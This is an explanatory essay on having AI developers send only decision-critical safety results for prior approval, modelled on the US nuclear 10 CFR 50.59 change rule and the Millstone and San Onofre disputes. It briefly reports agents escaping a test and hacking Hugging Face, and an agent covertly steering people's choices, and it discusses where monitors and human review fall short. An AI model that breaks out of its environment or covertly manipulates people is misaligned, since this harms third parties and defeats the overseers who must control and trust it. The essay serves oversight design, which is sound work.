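# Sending only decision-critical AI safety results for prior approval

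## What it means to send only some AI safety results for prior approval

AI safety researchers study whether an AI system could do serious harm and how to make that less likely. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this research themselves, and they have begun to hand it to the systems. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write code, run experiments and draft conclusions faster than people can read them. A developer could respond by deciding for itself which results a serious decision depends on and sending those to a reviewer, who must agree before anyone acts on them. Everything else would go ahead, subject to later checks. US regulators have divided work in roughly this way for decades at nuclear power plants and medical device makers.

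### The terms

A *safety result* is a finding, method or measurement that somebody offers as evidence about an AI system's safety, whether a person or an AI produced it. A hypothetical example is a test score showing that a model cannot complete a set of hacking tasks. A safety result is *decision-critical* if an error in it could change a high-stakes decision, such as whether to train a model, deploy it or remove a safeguard. The hacking score becomes decision-critical once a company relies on it to release the model without extra protections.

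*Prior approval* is permission that a reviewer outside the team must give before anyone acts on a result or makes a change. For example, a safety committee might have to accept the hacking score before the release could go ahead. *Self-screening* is the developer's decision about whether a result or change needs that permission. An engineer self-screens when they update the hacking test, decide that the update changes nothing important, and carry on. A *retrospective audit* is a later check of results and changes that went ahead without approval. For example, an auditor might pick thirty of last year's self-screened updates and recheck the engineer's reasoning.

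A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a coding agent is safe enough to work on company servers because it cannot switch off the monitoring there, and attach the tests that support each step of the argument. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI lists safety cases among the processes it has newly introduced. Once a reviewer has accepted a safety case, it can serve as the *approved basis*, the document people use to judge later changes.

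### One result, from experiment to decision

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety experiment that AI agents had run almost entirely on their own. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, describes the set-up. The agents received an open problem: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The task has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. What counts is the share of the distance between them:

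share recovered = (score reached − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, for example, recovering 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4.

A review could have stopped this result at several points. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric before the agents started, so a reviewer who thought the rubric rewarded the wrong thing could have objected then, with almost no effort. After the run, a reviewer could have repeated it or looked for a trick that raised the score without solving the problem. A reviewer could also have asked whether the method works on larger models. Anthropic reports that it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

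The rest of the path is hypothetical. Suppose a developer repaired the method and wanted to use it. An engineer would first merge the code into the training system. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge, so a faulty change might be caught there, but a bug check does not establish whether the finding behind the code is true. Next, someone would cite the 97% in a safety case as a reason to let a weak model monitor a strong one with fewer people watching. The result becomes decision-critical at this point, and the scheme would require prior approval here, while those people are still watching. The last step is the decision itself. OpenAI, for instance, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

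The 97% figure stayed the same while its use changed. A developer who screened the result only once, on the day the agents produced it, would have had good grounds not to send it for prior approval.

### How much there is to review

The case for reviewing only some results depends on how much work there is, and the best public numbers on that come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Its figures are reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and a Reuters report by Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's most recent figures are in its *Research acceleration*, from November. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research,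 which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked out what both companies' disclosures imply about human review. In the table, a transcript or trajectory is the record of what an agent did in one session.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | Share of AI research and development in August 2026 that Claude "leads": it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | Mint |
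| Anthropic | over 90% | Share of the same work in which AI at least collaborates | Mint |
| Anthropic | about 30,000 | Agents at work at any one time on the main internal platform | Soni |
| Anthropic | 1 in 47,000 | Agent decisions that a monitor blocked in advance, out of more than a billion in August | Soni |
| Anthropic | about 100,000 a week | Transcripts that a second monitor flags afterwards for more automated review | Mint |
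| Anthropic | about 50 a week | Flagged transcripts that go on to people | Mint |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | Workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour in the research organisation | Pistillo and colleagues |
| OpenAI | 46% | Estimated success rate of unaided agents in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (23% in March) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 0.001–0.01% | Share of internal coding trajectories that the monitoring system escalated for review | Pistillo and colleagues |

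The 26% figure had been below 1% in February, according to Business Today, while Soni says it started at 1% in March. Either way, the growth took about half a year.

By Anthropic's figures, people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts. Anthropic does not report the total, but it reports that the second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply between 50 and 100 million transcripts, of which people read 50. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

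These figures count agent activity, not research findings, so they don't show that people check only one safety result in a million. Most of the activity is probably not safety research. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. One finding can also draw on many transcripts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counts work that may involve hundreds of simultaneous agent runs as a single "contribution". The monitors also look mainly for harmful or unauthorised behaviour, so they would find little to flag in an agent that behaved well but reached a false conclusion.

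So a routing rule would have to sort fewer results than the transcript counts suggest, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The published figures aren't enough to work out how many fewer.

It would still be hard to review all of it, because checking one result properly may mean going back through the work beneath it, which can be enormous. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, on which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody had to read them all because a machine could verify the answer, but there is no such check for claims like "this model will not sabotage its own tests".

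A human signature also does not guarantee human judgement. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people working with it chose that option 86% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition of AI-led work has a person approve the output but does not require them to understand it. A rule that sent everything to people would produce many approvals, and it is doubtful that most would be worth much.

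The other option is to let AI systems review everything, which they already do to a large extent. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that it would have caught about a third of them. This makes it a useful filter, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but it is a weak basis for an irreversible decision, especially as the AI that checks a safety result may share the blind spots of the AI that produced it.

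### Two ways to route a result wrongly

Any rule that sends only some results for prior approval can err by sending a result that nothing important depends on, or by letting a decision-critical one through without it. The second error is *under-classification*, which means placing a result or change in a lower review tier than the rule requires.

Sending too many results for approval takes time and money, and some of the work it delays is safety work. OpenAI's experience after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives some idea of the burden. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing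 it covers. OpenAI built this system to catch misbehaving agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to the burden of reviewing research results, but a rule of "when in doubt, stop" would create the same kinds of delays and overhead.

Letting a critical result through without approval does harm only if the result is wrong, and the harm comes later. A company may train on a flawed method, or release a model because of a test that did not measure what everyone thought it measured. Flaws that get into a trained model are expensive to remove because the developer has to train it again, and Bodkin and colleagues add that they may be impossible to detect. How soon someone notices a problem also matters. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its newer monitoring in place, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according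 to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A wrong safety result that nobody sends for approval may not trigger any alert.

Missing fewer critical results generally means sending reviewers more unimportant ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer produces 10,000 safety results a year, of which 20 are decision-critical. If a rule sends 1% of the unimportant results for approval and misses 10% of the critical ones (2 results), reviewers have about 118 results to read. If a more cautious rule sends 5% of the unimportant results and misses 5% of the critical ones (1 result), they have about 518 to read, so catching one more critical result takes about 400 more reviews.

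Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a review can achieve. Let *q* be the chance that a result is wrong in a way that would change the decision, *r* the chance that a reviewer would notice, *D* the damage from deciding wrongly and *c* the cost of the review, delay included. Sending the result up is worthwhile when

*q* × *r* × *D* > *c*

*r* falls as more results are sent for approval, so even when catastrophic damage makes *D* very large, that doesn't by itself justify sending nearly everything. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 transcripts a week, which would take 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers under such pressure will skim, and past some point a rule that sends more results for approval lets through more critical errors than one that sends fewer. It is also unclear how good human reviewers are to begin with.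 Apollo has tested both companies' automated monitors by planting flaws for them to find, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of that kind for the people who read what the monitors pass on.

### A design without a proponent

No one in AI safety research appears to have proposed or used the whole scheme, which combines self-screening against a written rule, prior approval for decision-critical results and retrospective audit of the rest. It is assembled from existing practices, and examples of its parts are easier to find. OpenAI's stage reviews assess models and their safeguards but do not sort individual findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes outside assessors who will have deep access to OpenAI's systems and will publish reports, but it mentions no power to refuse anything. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which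 go/no-go decisions they reserve for humans. That would supply half of a definition of "decision-critical", because it would identify the decisions but not the results behind them.

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose come closest. Independent auditors would select important research and question the people responsible for it, without letting them use AI to answer. A failing grade would halt further development of that work, and any release that depends on it, until the team fixed the problems. But the auditors choose what to examine, so the developer does no screening, and they test whether people understand the work rather than whether the result is true.

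The complete arrangement is found only outside AI. Under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a US nuclear plant may make many changes on its own judgement and must ask the regulator first only when a change meets listed criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk into stricter and lighter routes to market, and device makers first decide for themselves which later changes need a new submission. These are natural comparisons because the regulators face the same difficulty. There are far more changes than they could examine, a few of those changes could kill people, and the company making a change knows the details best and gains most from calling it minor. Both regimes also have long records, which include disputes.

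The comparison with nuclear plants and medical devices has limits. Those change through their parts, procedures and software, whereas a safety result is a claim that can become critical even if its wording stays the same. Bodkin and colleagues also observe that the rules for certifying nuclear operators and other professionals concern engineered systems whose theory is well understood, which is not yet true of AI models. The same worry applies to self-screening. An engineer who judges that a new valve adds almost no risk can draw on an established account of how valves fail, but an AI developer who makes the same judgement about a new training method often has nothing comparable.

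## How US nuclear plants screen their own changes under 10 CFR 50.59

A company that runs a US nuclear power plant, called a *licensee*, holds a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Over a plant's decades of operation, the licensee replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and loads new kinds of fuel. The rule for such changes is 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It dates from 1962, and its present criteria come from a 1999 revision. A change needs prior approval, in the form of a licence amendment, if it affects certain licence conditions or meets any of eight criteria.

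### The safety analysis report as the approved basis

A licensee needs a description of the plant to judge whether a change would make it less safe. That description is the final safety analysis report (FSAR), which the licensee submits when it applies for a licence and updates afterwards. The FSAR covers the plant's equipment, how well each item must perform, and operating procedures, including how quickly the analysis assumes operators will respond. It also includes the calculations showing that the equipment would work as required in an accident.

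According to the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), the rule is meant to ensure that licensees check proposed changes against the final safety analysis report (FSAR) and seek approval before making any that could affect the NRC's grounds for issuing the licence. The FSAR therefore serves as the approved basis for this check.

This basis changes with the plant, because a licensee must count every change made since its last update to the NRC as well as those in the update. For example, if a plant fitted a slower valve in March, an engineer assessing a new pump in June must assume the slower valve, even though the NRC's copy of the report still describes the old one.

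The rule also applies to accidental changes. The NRC's inspection guidance, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), covers plants that turn out to differ from their FSAR because of an old mistake. If the licensee doesn't restore the original condition, it must review the difference under the rule as it would a deliberate change. The guidance also warns that the FSAR may not be enough for a good evaluation. Engineers often need the NRC's safety evaluations and its past correspondence with the plant.

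### A change on its way through the rule

Suppose a plant wants to replace the analogue controls with digital ones on its feedwater system, which supplies the water that the plant turns into steam. The example comes from draft industry guidance sent to the NRC by Pietrangelo (1999), a director at the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the nuclear industry.

The engineers first establish whether 50.59 applies. Licensees follow separate rules for some changes, such as changes to emergency plans and quality assurance programmes. Maintenance also falls outside 50.59, and the NRC distinguishes it by whether the plant returns to the same configuration afterwards. Taking a pump apart and putting it back together is maintenance, but replacing analogue controls with digital ones is not. A temporary alteration that supports maintenance can also stay outside the rule, unless the licensee expects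 to leave it in place for more than 90 days while the reactor is at power.

The engineers must also check whether the new controls would require a change to the *technical specifications*, the operating requirements built into the licence. If so, the licensee needs an amendment, and the engineers do not need to work through the eight criteria.

In the next step, which the industry calls screening, the engineers ask whether the change could adversely affect a function that the FSAR describes, how operators perform or control that function, or a calculation showing that it works. If they can't rule out an adverse effect, they must do a full evaluation. An equivalent replacement part or a purely administrative change would normally not need one. The digital controls probably would, since software can fail in ways that the old controls could not.

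Screening a change involves looking for its indirect effects as well as looking up the altered part in the FSAR. The NRC cautions that an engineer who only searches the text for keywords may miss these effects. In an example from Pietrangelo's draft, extra heat load on a non-safety heat exchanger can weaken the cooling of safety equipment.

In the full evaluation, the engineers test the change against each of the eight criteria. For the feedwater controls, the outcome depends largely on how they can fail. The old controls could set the water flow too high, set it too low or freeze at their last setting. If a failure of the digital controls can only have those same results, the change does not create a malfunction with a new result, even though the cause is new. But if one software fault could disable two sets of equipment that the analysis treats as independent, the engineers have to investigate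 further.

They also have to judge whether a change makes a malfunction more likely, which is harder. The NRC said in its comments on an earlier draft that the reliability of digital systems is extremely difficult to quantify or even estimate. So despite its long engineering record, the nuclear industry has had to apply this rule to technology whose failure rates it could not calculate with confidence.

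### The eight criteria

Prior approval is necessary if a change would do any one of the things in this table. The examples are invented.

| | The change would… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make an accident that the FSAR already analyses more frequent, by more than a minimal amount | A new pipe material corrodes faster, so a coolant leak is more likely |
| 2 | Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more likely, by more than a minimal amount | A cheaper circuit breaker makes an emergency generator less likely to start |
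| 3 | Increase the radiation dose from an analysed accident by more than a minimal amount | A valve closes more slowly, so more radioactive gas escapes |
| 4 | Increase the radiation dose from an analysed malfunction by more than a minimal amount | A wider vent lets out more gas if its valve sticks open |
| 5 | Make possible a type of accident that the FSAR does not analyse | A new hydrogen line creates an explosion risk where there was none |
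| 6 | Make possible a malfunction of important safety equipment with a result that the FSAR does not analyse | One software fault can stop two pumps that the analysis assumes will fail separately |
| 7 | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Pressure in the containment building could rise above its design pressure |
| 8 | Depart from a method of evaluation that the FSAR uses to show the plant is safe | A new computer model predicts cooler fuel than the old one |

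A licensee cannot trade one criterion off against another. If a change makes an accident twice as frequent but halves the dose it would cause, the change still requires approval because of the higher frequency. A licensee also cannot combine a harmful change with a beneficial one to avoid review, unless the two depend on each other to work.

The burden of proof shifts as a change moves through the procedure. At screening, a change goes on to a full evaluation if there is doubt. Under the second criterion of that evaluation, the NRC looks for "some reason to conclude" that a malfunction has become more likely, and the licensee does not have to prove that this is impossible. This keeps speculative worries from blocking ordinary work, but it favours changes whose risks nobody understands well enough to give a reason for concern.

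The fifth criterion is similarly limited. It covers a new accident if engineers would have had to design for it had it been possible when they first analysed the plant, but not one that would require several independent failures at once.

The seventh criterion covers the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor's coolant system and the containment building. Unlike the first four, it has no exception for minimal increases, but a change can pass however little margin it leaves below the design limit. Suppose a containment building has a design pressure of 50 units and a calculated peak accident pressure of 40. A change could raise the peak to 49 and still pass this criterion, but not to 51. The licensee must calculate these figures with the method in the FSAR.

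### Making "more than a minimal increase" measurable

Four of the criteria depend on whether an increase is "more than minimal", and two engineers could easily disagree about that. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore wrote detailed guidance, NEI 96-07. After several rounds of comments, the NRC endorsed the November 2000 version in Regulatory Guide 1.187. Licensees may use other methods, which the NRC considers case by case. Before relying on an example in the guidance, they must check that it fits their own plant. The NRC has since revised its guide, most recently in *Guidance for Implementation of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021).

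The companies that benefit from a loose threshold helped to write it, but the NRC pushed back on the 1999 draft. For the second criterion, the industry had proposed that a malfunction could become up to twice as likely before the increase counted as more than minimal. The NRC found this reasonable for a single component but asked what the doubling applied to. For example, a licensee altering a circuit breaker on an emergency diesel generator would need to know whether to assess the breaker, the generator or the whole electrical supply.

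An invented example shows why it asked. Suppose the generator fails to start 20 times in 1,000 attempts, and the breaker causes one of those failures. A worse breaker that causes three failures triples the breaker's failure rate, but raises the generator's failures only 10%, to 22 in 1,000. The change therefore needs prior approval if the factor of two is applied to the breaker, but not if it is applied to the generator. Pietrangelo responded with new wording, under which licensees should apply the factor of two to the component if the change affects a component, and to a whole set of equipment if the change affects sets that back each other up.

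For the first criterion, the NRC's 2001 guidance refers to a "discernible, attributable increase" in how often an accident would happen and gives no such number.

For radiation doses, the guidance has a formula. An increase is no more than minimal if the new dose stays at or below

current calculated dose + 10% × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

The new dose must also not exceed the value for that type of accident in the Standard Review Plan, the guidance NRC staff use to assess a plant.

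Suppose an accident has a regulatory limit of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), a current calculated dose of 5 rem and a Standard Review Plan value of 6 rem. The gap between the current dose and the limit is 20 rem, and 10% of that is 2 rem, so the formula alone would allow 7 rem. The Standard Review Plan value is lower, so the licensee can go no higher than 6 rem without prior approval. A new valve that raises the calculated dose to 5.8 rem passes this test, but one that raises it to 6.5 rem needs prior approval, even though 6.5 rem is far below the regulatory limit.

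The NRC doesn't require approval for a change in predicted dose of around 0.1 rem, even if the change fails the test. This exception matters most at plants where the NRC has already accepted a dose above the Standard Review Plan value. Those plants have no remaining margin, so they need NRC approval for any larger increase.

The ceiling also limits *cumulative drift*, in which steps each too small to need prior approval add up to a large departure from the approved basis. Once the 5.8 rem valve is in place, 5.8 rem becomes the current dose for the next change. Without a ceiling, a licensee could use 10% of the remaining gap to the limit each time. Seven such changes would take the dose from 5 rem to about 15.4 rem, more than half the distance to the limit, and none would need approval under the dose test. With a ceiling of 6 rem, the first of them would need approval. A test that only compares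 each change with the one before it does not limit this drift, however small the steps it allows.

### Changing the calculation instead of the plant

All these tests depend on calculated numbers, so a licensee could also pass them by changing the calculation. The eighth criterion, which prevents this, is the closest to AI safety research, where a safety result is itself part of the evaluation.

Suppose the engineers in the dose example adopt a new computer model that calculates a dose of 4 rem instead of 5. The plant has not changed, but under the 6 rem ceiling the licensee would now have 2 rem of room for future changes instead of 1. The new model may well be more accurate, and the NRC may approve it, but the licensee cannot decide on its own to use it.

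Under the rule, a plant departs from the method if it changes any element of it, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Switching to a different method is also a departure, unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended application.

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a revised method is "conservative" if it gives results closer to the limit, because that leaves less room for later changes. A model that put the dose at 5.5 rem would be conservative, and the licensee could adopt it without asking the NRC first. For a change to the plant itself, however, a result further from the limit is conservative, because the plant has actually gained margin.

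Results are "essentially the same" if the differences are small and do not affect whether the analysis is acceptable. In the 1999 draft's example, engineers move a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation, run cases on both machines, and find differences of less than 1%, which is within the margin of error. Engineers could not skip this comparison by arguing that moving a program to another computer is harmless, because the NRC had insisted that the standard applied to the results. A licensee also may not use even a small difference to argue that the plant now meets a limit.

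A licensee that adopts a method the NRC has approved elsewhere must use all of it and follow the conditions of the approval. It can't, for example, use only the parts that lower the calculated dose.

Changing the method and the plant together can also hide part of the plant change's effect. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that licensees must calculate "before" and "after" with the same valid method, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026. In the running example, suppose a new valve adds 1.5 rem. The old model gives 5 rem before and 6.5 after, which is above the ceiling. The new model gives 4 before and 5.5 after. An engineer who compared the old model's "before" with the new model's "after" would see an increase of only 0.5 rem and might conclude that the valve needed no approval.

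The criterion covers only how the calculation works, such as its treatment of uncertainty and its equations for physical processes. Flow rates, temperatures and equipment response times are inputs, and a licensee assesses changes to inputs under the other seven criteria.

It also covers only methods that the FSAR describes, and in 1999 the NRC and the industry disagreed about what counts as described. An earlier draft of the guidance would have let licensees screen out changes to a method that did not affect the FSAR's description of it. The NRC objected that these descriptions are generally incomplete, so important changes could escape review. In the revised draft, Pietrangelo accepted that a method counts as described if the FSAR identifies it as the one used for a specific analysis. A mention in a list of references would not normally be enough. If the FSAR names only a computer program,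 the licensee could screen out changes to the program that stay within the restrictions on its use, including some that might not have been screened out if the FSAR had described the program in more detail.

### What the licensee writes down and what the NRC sees

A licensee that evaluates a change and decides it needs no approval must explain why in writing. The NRC does not accept a checklist. The explanation can be brief for a minor change, but another qualified person must be able to follow the reasoning without asking whoever wrote it. It should list the documents the engineers consulted and the assumptions they made. Licensees keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years.

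At least every 24 months, the licensee sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. The report is notice after the fact, and a change may have been in operation for nearly two years by then. The NRC's silence in the meantime does not mean it has approved the change.

Changes that plants screen out do not appear in these reports. Section 50.59 does not specifically require licensees to document screening decisions either, although the NRC expects them to keep records under separate quality assurance rules. So the NRC can count the evaluations and amendment requests that a plant sends it, but the number of screened-out changes can only be found in the plant's own files. This is a serious gap for anyone designing a similar scheme, because screened-out changes are probably the largest group, and without knowing their number nobody can work out what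 share of all changes receives prior approval or how often screening goes wrong.

Inspection, in effect a retrospective audit, is the main way to find such errors. The NRC's inspection manual includes a procedure for evaluations under this rule and others for permanent and temporary modifications. A further chapter (NRC, 2021) gives NRC staff the background they need to review a licensee's evaluations. These reviews depend on the licensee's written explanation, because an inspector can disagree with a recorded assumption years later but has little to work with if the file contains only ticked boxes.

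### Part 53 and the proposal to revise 50.59

Part 53, a newer set of rules, treats changes somewhat differently. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reports that the NRC affirmed the rules on 25 March 2026 as a voluntary route to a licence, and that they centre on probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers doing this assessment estimate how often different chains of failures would occur and how much harm each would do.

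The change criteria are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Licensing-basis information*. Several of them set fixed lines where 50.59 measures an increase. A licensee needs an amendment if, for example, a change would

- make a chain of events significant to the plant's overall risk when it was not before;
- push a chain of events past the plant's evaluation criteria, or total risk past the plant's objective;
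- downgrade the classification of safety-related equipment;
- weaken the plant's layers of backup protection by more than a minimal amount.

Fixed limits allow larger changes. If a plant's total risk were a tenth of its objective, a change could double that risk without exceeding the objective, though it might well fail another test. To compensate, Part 53 requires licensees to update their safety analysis every 24 months with the combined effect on safety margins of all changes since the last update. Section 50.59 itself requires licensees to account for earlier changes when they assess a new one, but not to report the combined effect to the NRC.

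Part 53 keeps a version of the eighth criterion that covers the methods licensees use to analyse the accidents a plant must be able to withstand. This version adds one more exception, for methods a licensee can use under an industry standard that the NRC has endorsed.

The proposed rule of July 2026 would change 50.59 itself in two ways. First, licensees could use risk figures, mainly the expected frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large, early release of radioactive material, to show that an increase under the first or second criterion is minimal. Engineers might calculate, for instance, that a new valve raises expected core damage from 10 to 10.1 events per million years of operation. The NRC would need to have accepted the risk model in an earlier application, and the change would still have to preserve safety margins and backup protection. Using risk figures would be optional,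 and the other six criteria would stay in place.

The second amendment would loosen the criterion on methods. A licensee could set up a programme to test its computer models, including by comparing them with real data and estimating their uncertainty. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular evaluation method, the licensee could revise or replace that method without further approval, as long as the result met the programme's standards.

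The NRC supports this change because many plants still use methods from their original safety reports, although modern ones are more realistic. If every improvement requires a licence amendment, licensees have a reason to keep the less realistic methods. That is a fair objection to the present rule, which delays better methods as well as those that only make results look better.

The argument is weaker for new reactor designs, which the NRC expects to benefit most. The NRC acknowledges that these designs often lack extensive experimental data when they are first licensed, and proposes that their operators update the models as data comes in. But a testing programme depends on the data it tests against, so it would be least able to catch errors early on, when the models are most likely to be wrong.

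The proposal is not yet law. In Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says he aims for the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Approving these programmes would take expertise, because the NRC says a generic programme would not be enough and each method needs its own. The agency is losing staff at an unusual rate, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those who had left were the most senior and experienced.

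## Two nuclear cases in which self-screening was disputed

The eight criteria grew out of a dispute about refuelling at Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut that had gradually departed from its approved basis. The argument about self-screening started again in 2012, when a new steam generator failed at San Onofre in California. The design of the steam generators relied on a faulty calculation, and NRC officials disagreed about whether the operator had also screened the change wrongly.

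### How Millstone departed from its safety report

When a reactor refuels, hot spent fuel goes into a pool of water, and a cooling system carries the heat away. The analysis for Millstone Unit 1 assumed that a normal refuelling would put about a third of the reactor's fuel into the pool. The plant routinely moved all the fuel, which gave the cooling system more heat to remove. George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's operator, Northeast Utilities, raised the problem with his managers and petitioned the NRC in August 1995.

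Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, confirms that Unit 1 had refuelled outside its design basis (the conditions its analysis covered). Thompson, then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, reports that the discovery led the agency to review how plants in general used the rule.

NRC staff found that many safety reports were out of date. Licensees had to update them periodically, but neither they nor the NRC had made sure that the updates included every new analysis. This weakened 50.59, because the rule covers only what the report describes. If a plant modified a cooling system and left the change out of its report, a later change to the same system could fall outside the rule. Inspections in 1996 and 1997 found many mismatches between plants and their reports, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59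 Process To Replace* (2014), by the agency's internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

The staff also found that they and the licensees read the rule differently. At the time, a change needed approval if the probability of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". The staff took this to include any change whose effect on the probability was uncertain. Many licensees followed a 1989 industry guide that the NRC had never endorsed. In some cases, the guide let them raise a calculated radiation dose above the figure in the safety report. The staff said this broke the rule and could lead to enforcement.

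Thompson thought the rule had preserved safety margins where licensees applied it properly, and he did not conclude that self-screening had failed. The staff had concerns about only a small part of what licensees evaluated.

### From "unreviewed safety question" to "minimal increase"

Before 1999, a change needed approval if it raised an "unreviewed safety question". A change raised one if it might make an analysed accident or malfunction more likely or more harmful, if it might create a new type of either, or if it reduced a margin of safety on which the technical specifications relied. In the notice announcing the revised regulations, the NRC explained that it was dropping the term because people confused whether a change is safe with whether the NRC needs to review it, and a safe change can still need approval.

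The bigger amendment allowed "minimal" increases in risk. The NRC argued that a strict reading of the old wording had burdened the industry without clear benefits for safety. It also noted that when it originally licensed the plants, reviewers had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen once in a plant's life and those not expected at all, and had assumed equipment failures without estimating how often they would occur. A very small increase in probability was therefore unlikely to overturn a licensing decision. The analyses also used cautious assumptions, and the most important limits were in the technical specifications, which licensees could not change without approval.

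This argument is good for a single change but weaker for many small changes that add up. The NRC acknowledged that risk in 1998, when it proposed amending the Code of Federal Regulations, and weighed it against the time that licensees and its own staff would otherwise spend on inconsequential reviews. The ceiling described earlier limits the cumulative increase in radiation doses, but the criterion on accident frequency has no comparable ceiling.

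The NRC staff had trouble defining "minimal." In *Plans for Final Rule*, Travers (1999), the NRC's executive director for operations, reports that the commissioners wanted it to allow more than a "negligible" increase. He told them that his staff had looked for a number and found none that suited every accident and malfunction. Without one, he wrote, engineers could not tell the two words apart in practice. The industry had also said its guidance would keep "negligible" as the standard. Some commenters wanted to use probabilistic risk assessments, but the NRC replied that this would require more fundamental changes to the rule. The July 2026 proposal would allow such assessments for the first two criteria.

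The NRC rejected some requests to loosen the test. Some commenters wanted to ask permission only when a dose reached the regulatory limit, but the NRC refused because the rule was meant to let it check the licensee's work before a change took effect. It also counted some changes as more than minimal no matter how small their calculated effect, such as one that broke a commitment to keep backup equipment separate.

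The industry largely got the test it wanted on safety margins. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed replacing the old margin test with limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, along with controls on calculation methods. NRC staff worried that this was too narrow and wanted to include the systems that protect those barriers. The final rule adopted the barrier limits but did not include those systems. The controls on methods became the eighth criterion, which was central to the San Onofre dispute.

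### What San Onofre's operator sent for approval

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them, so the tubes are also a barrier against radiation. By the early 2000s the steam generators in San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 were wearing out. The operator, Southern California Edison, ordered four replacements from the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. They were as tall as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were made of a new alloy, and the bars meant to stop them vibrating had been redesigned.

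Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would make the replacement under 50.59. The environmental group Friends of the Earth later complained that Edison had asked bidders for a design that would need no licence amendment. The NRC replied in its October 2015 *Revised Director’s Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* that this was acceptable, since its approved guidance lets a licensee redesign a change until it no longer needs approval. That is reasonable if the redesign makes the change safer or smaller, but such a contract also gives the supplier a commercial reason to present the change as small.

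Edison did ask for approval where the replacement altered the technical specifications. The NRC approved new criteria for inspecting and repairing the tubes, and a new figure for the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident, in June 2009. Edison screened the rest itself. Only three items went on to a full evaluation, and all of them concerned calculation methods:

- the computer program for analysing mechanical stress;
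- the earthquake analysis for components inside the reactor vessel;
- the analysis of how thin the tube walls could become.

Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and concluded under the eighth that it had not departed from an approved method. So nobody tested the physical differences between the old and new generators against the criteria on accidents and malfunctions.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, while six replacements had followed a licence amendment. The office also reported an industry average of about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor per year, so roughly one screened change in a hundred receives a full evaluation. The plants' regular reports to the NRC do not show this share.

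### The leak and its cause

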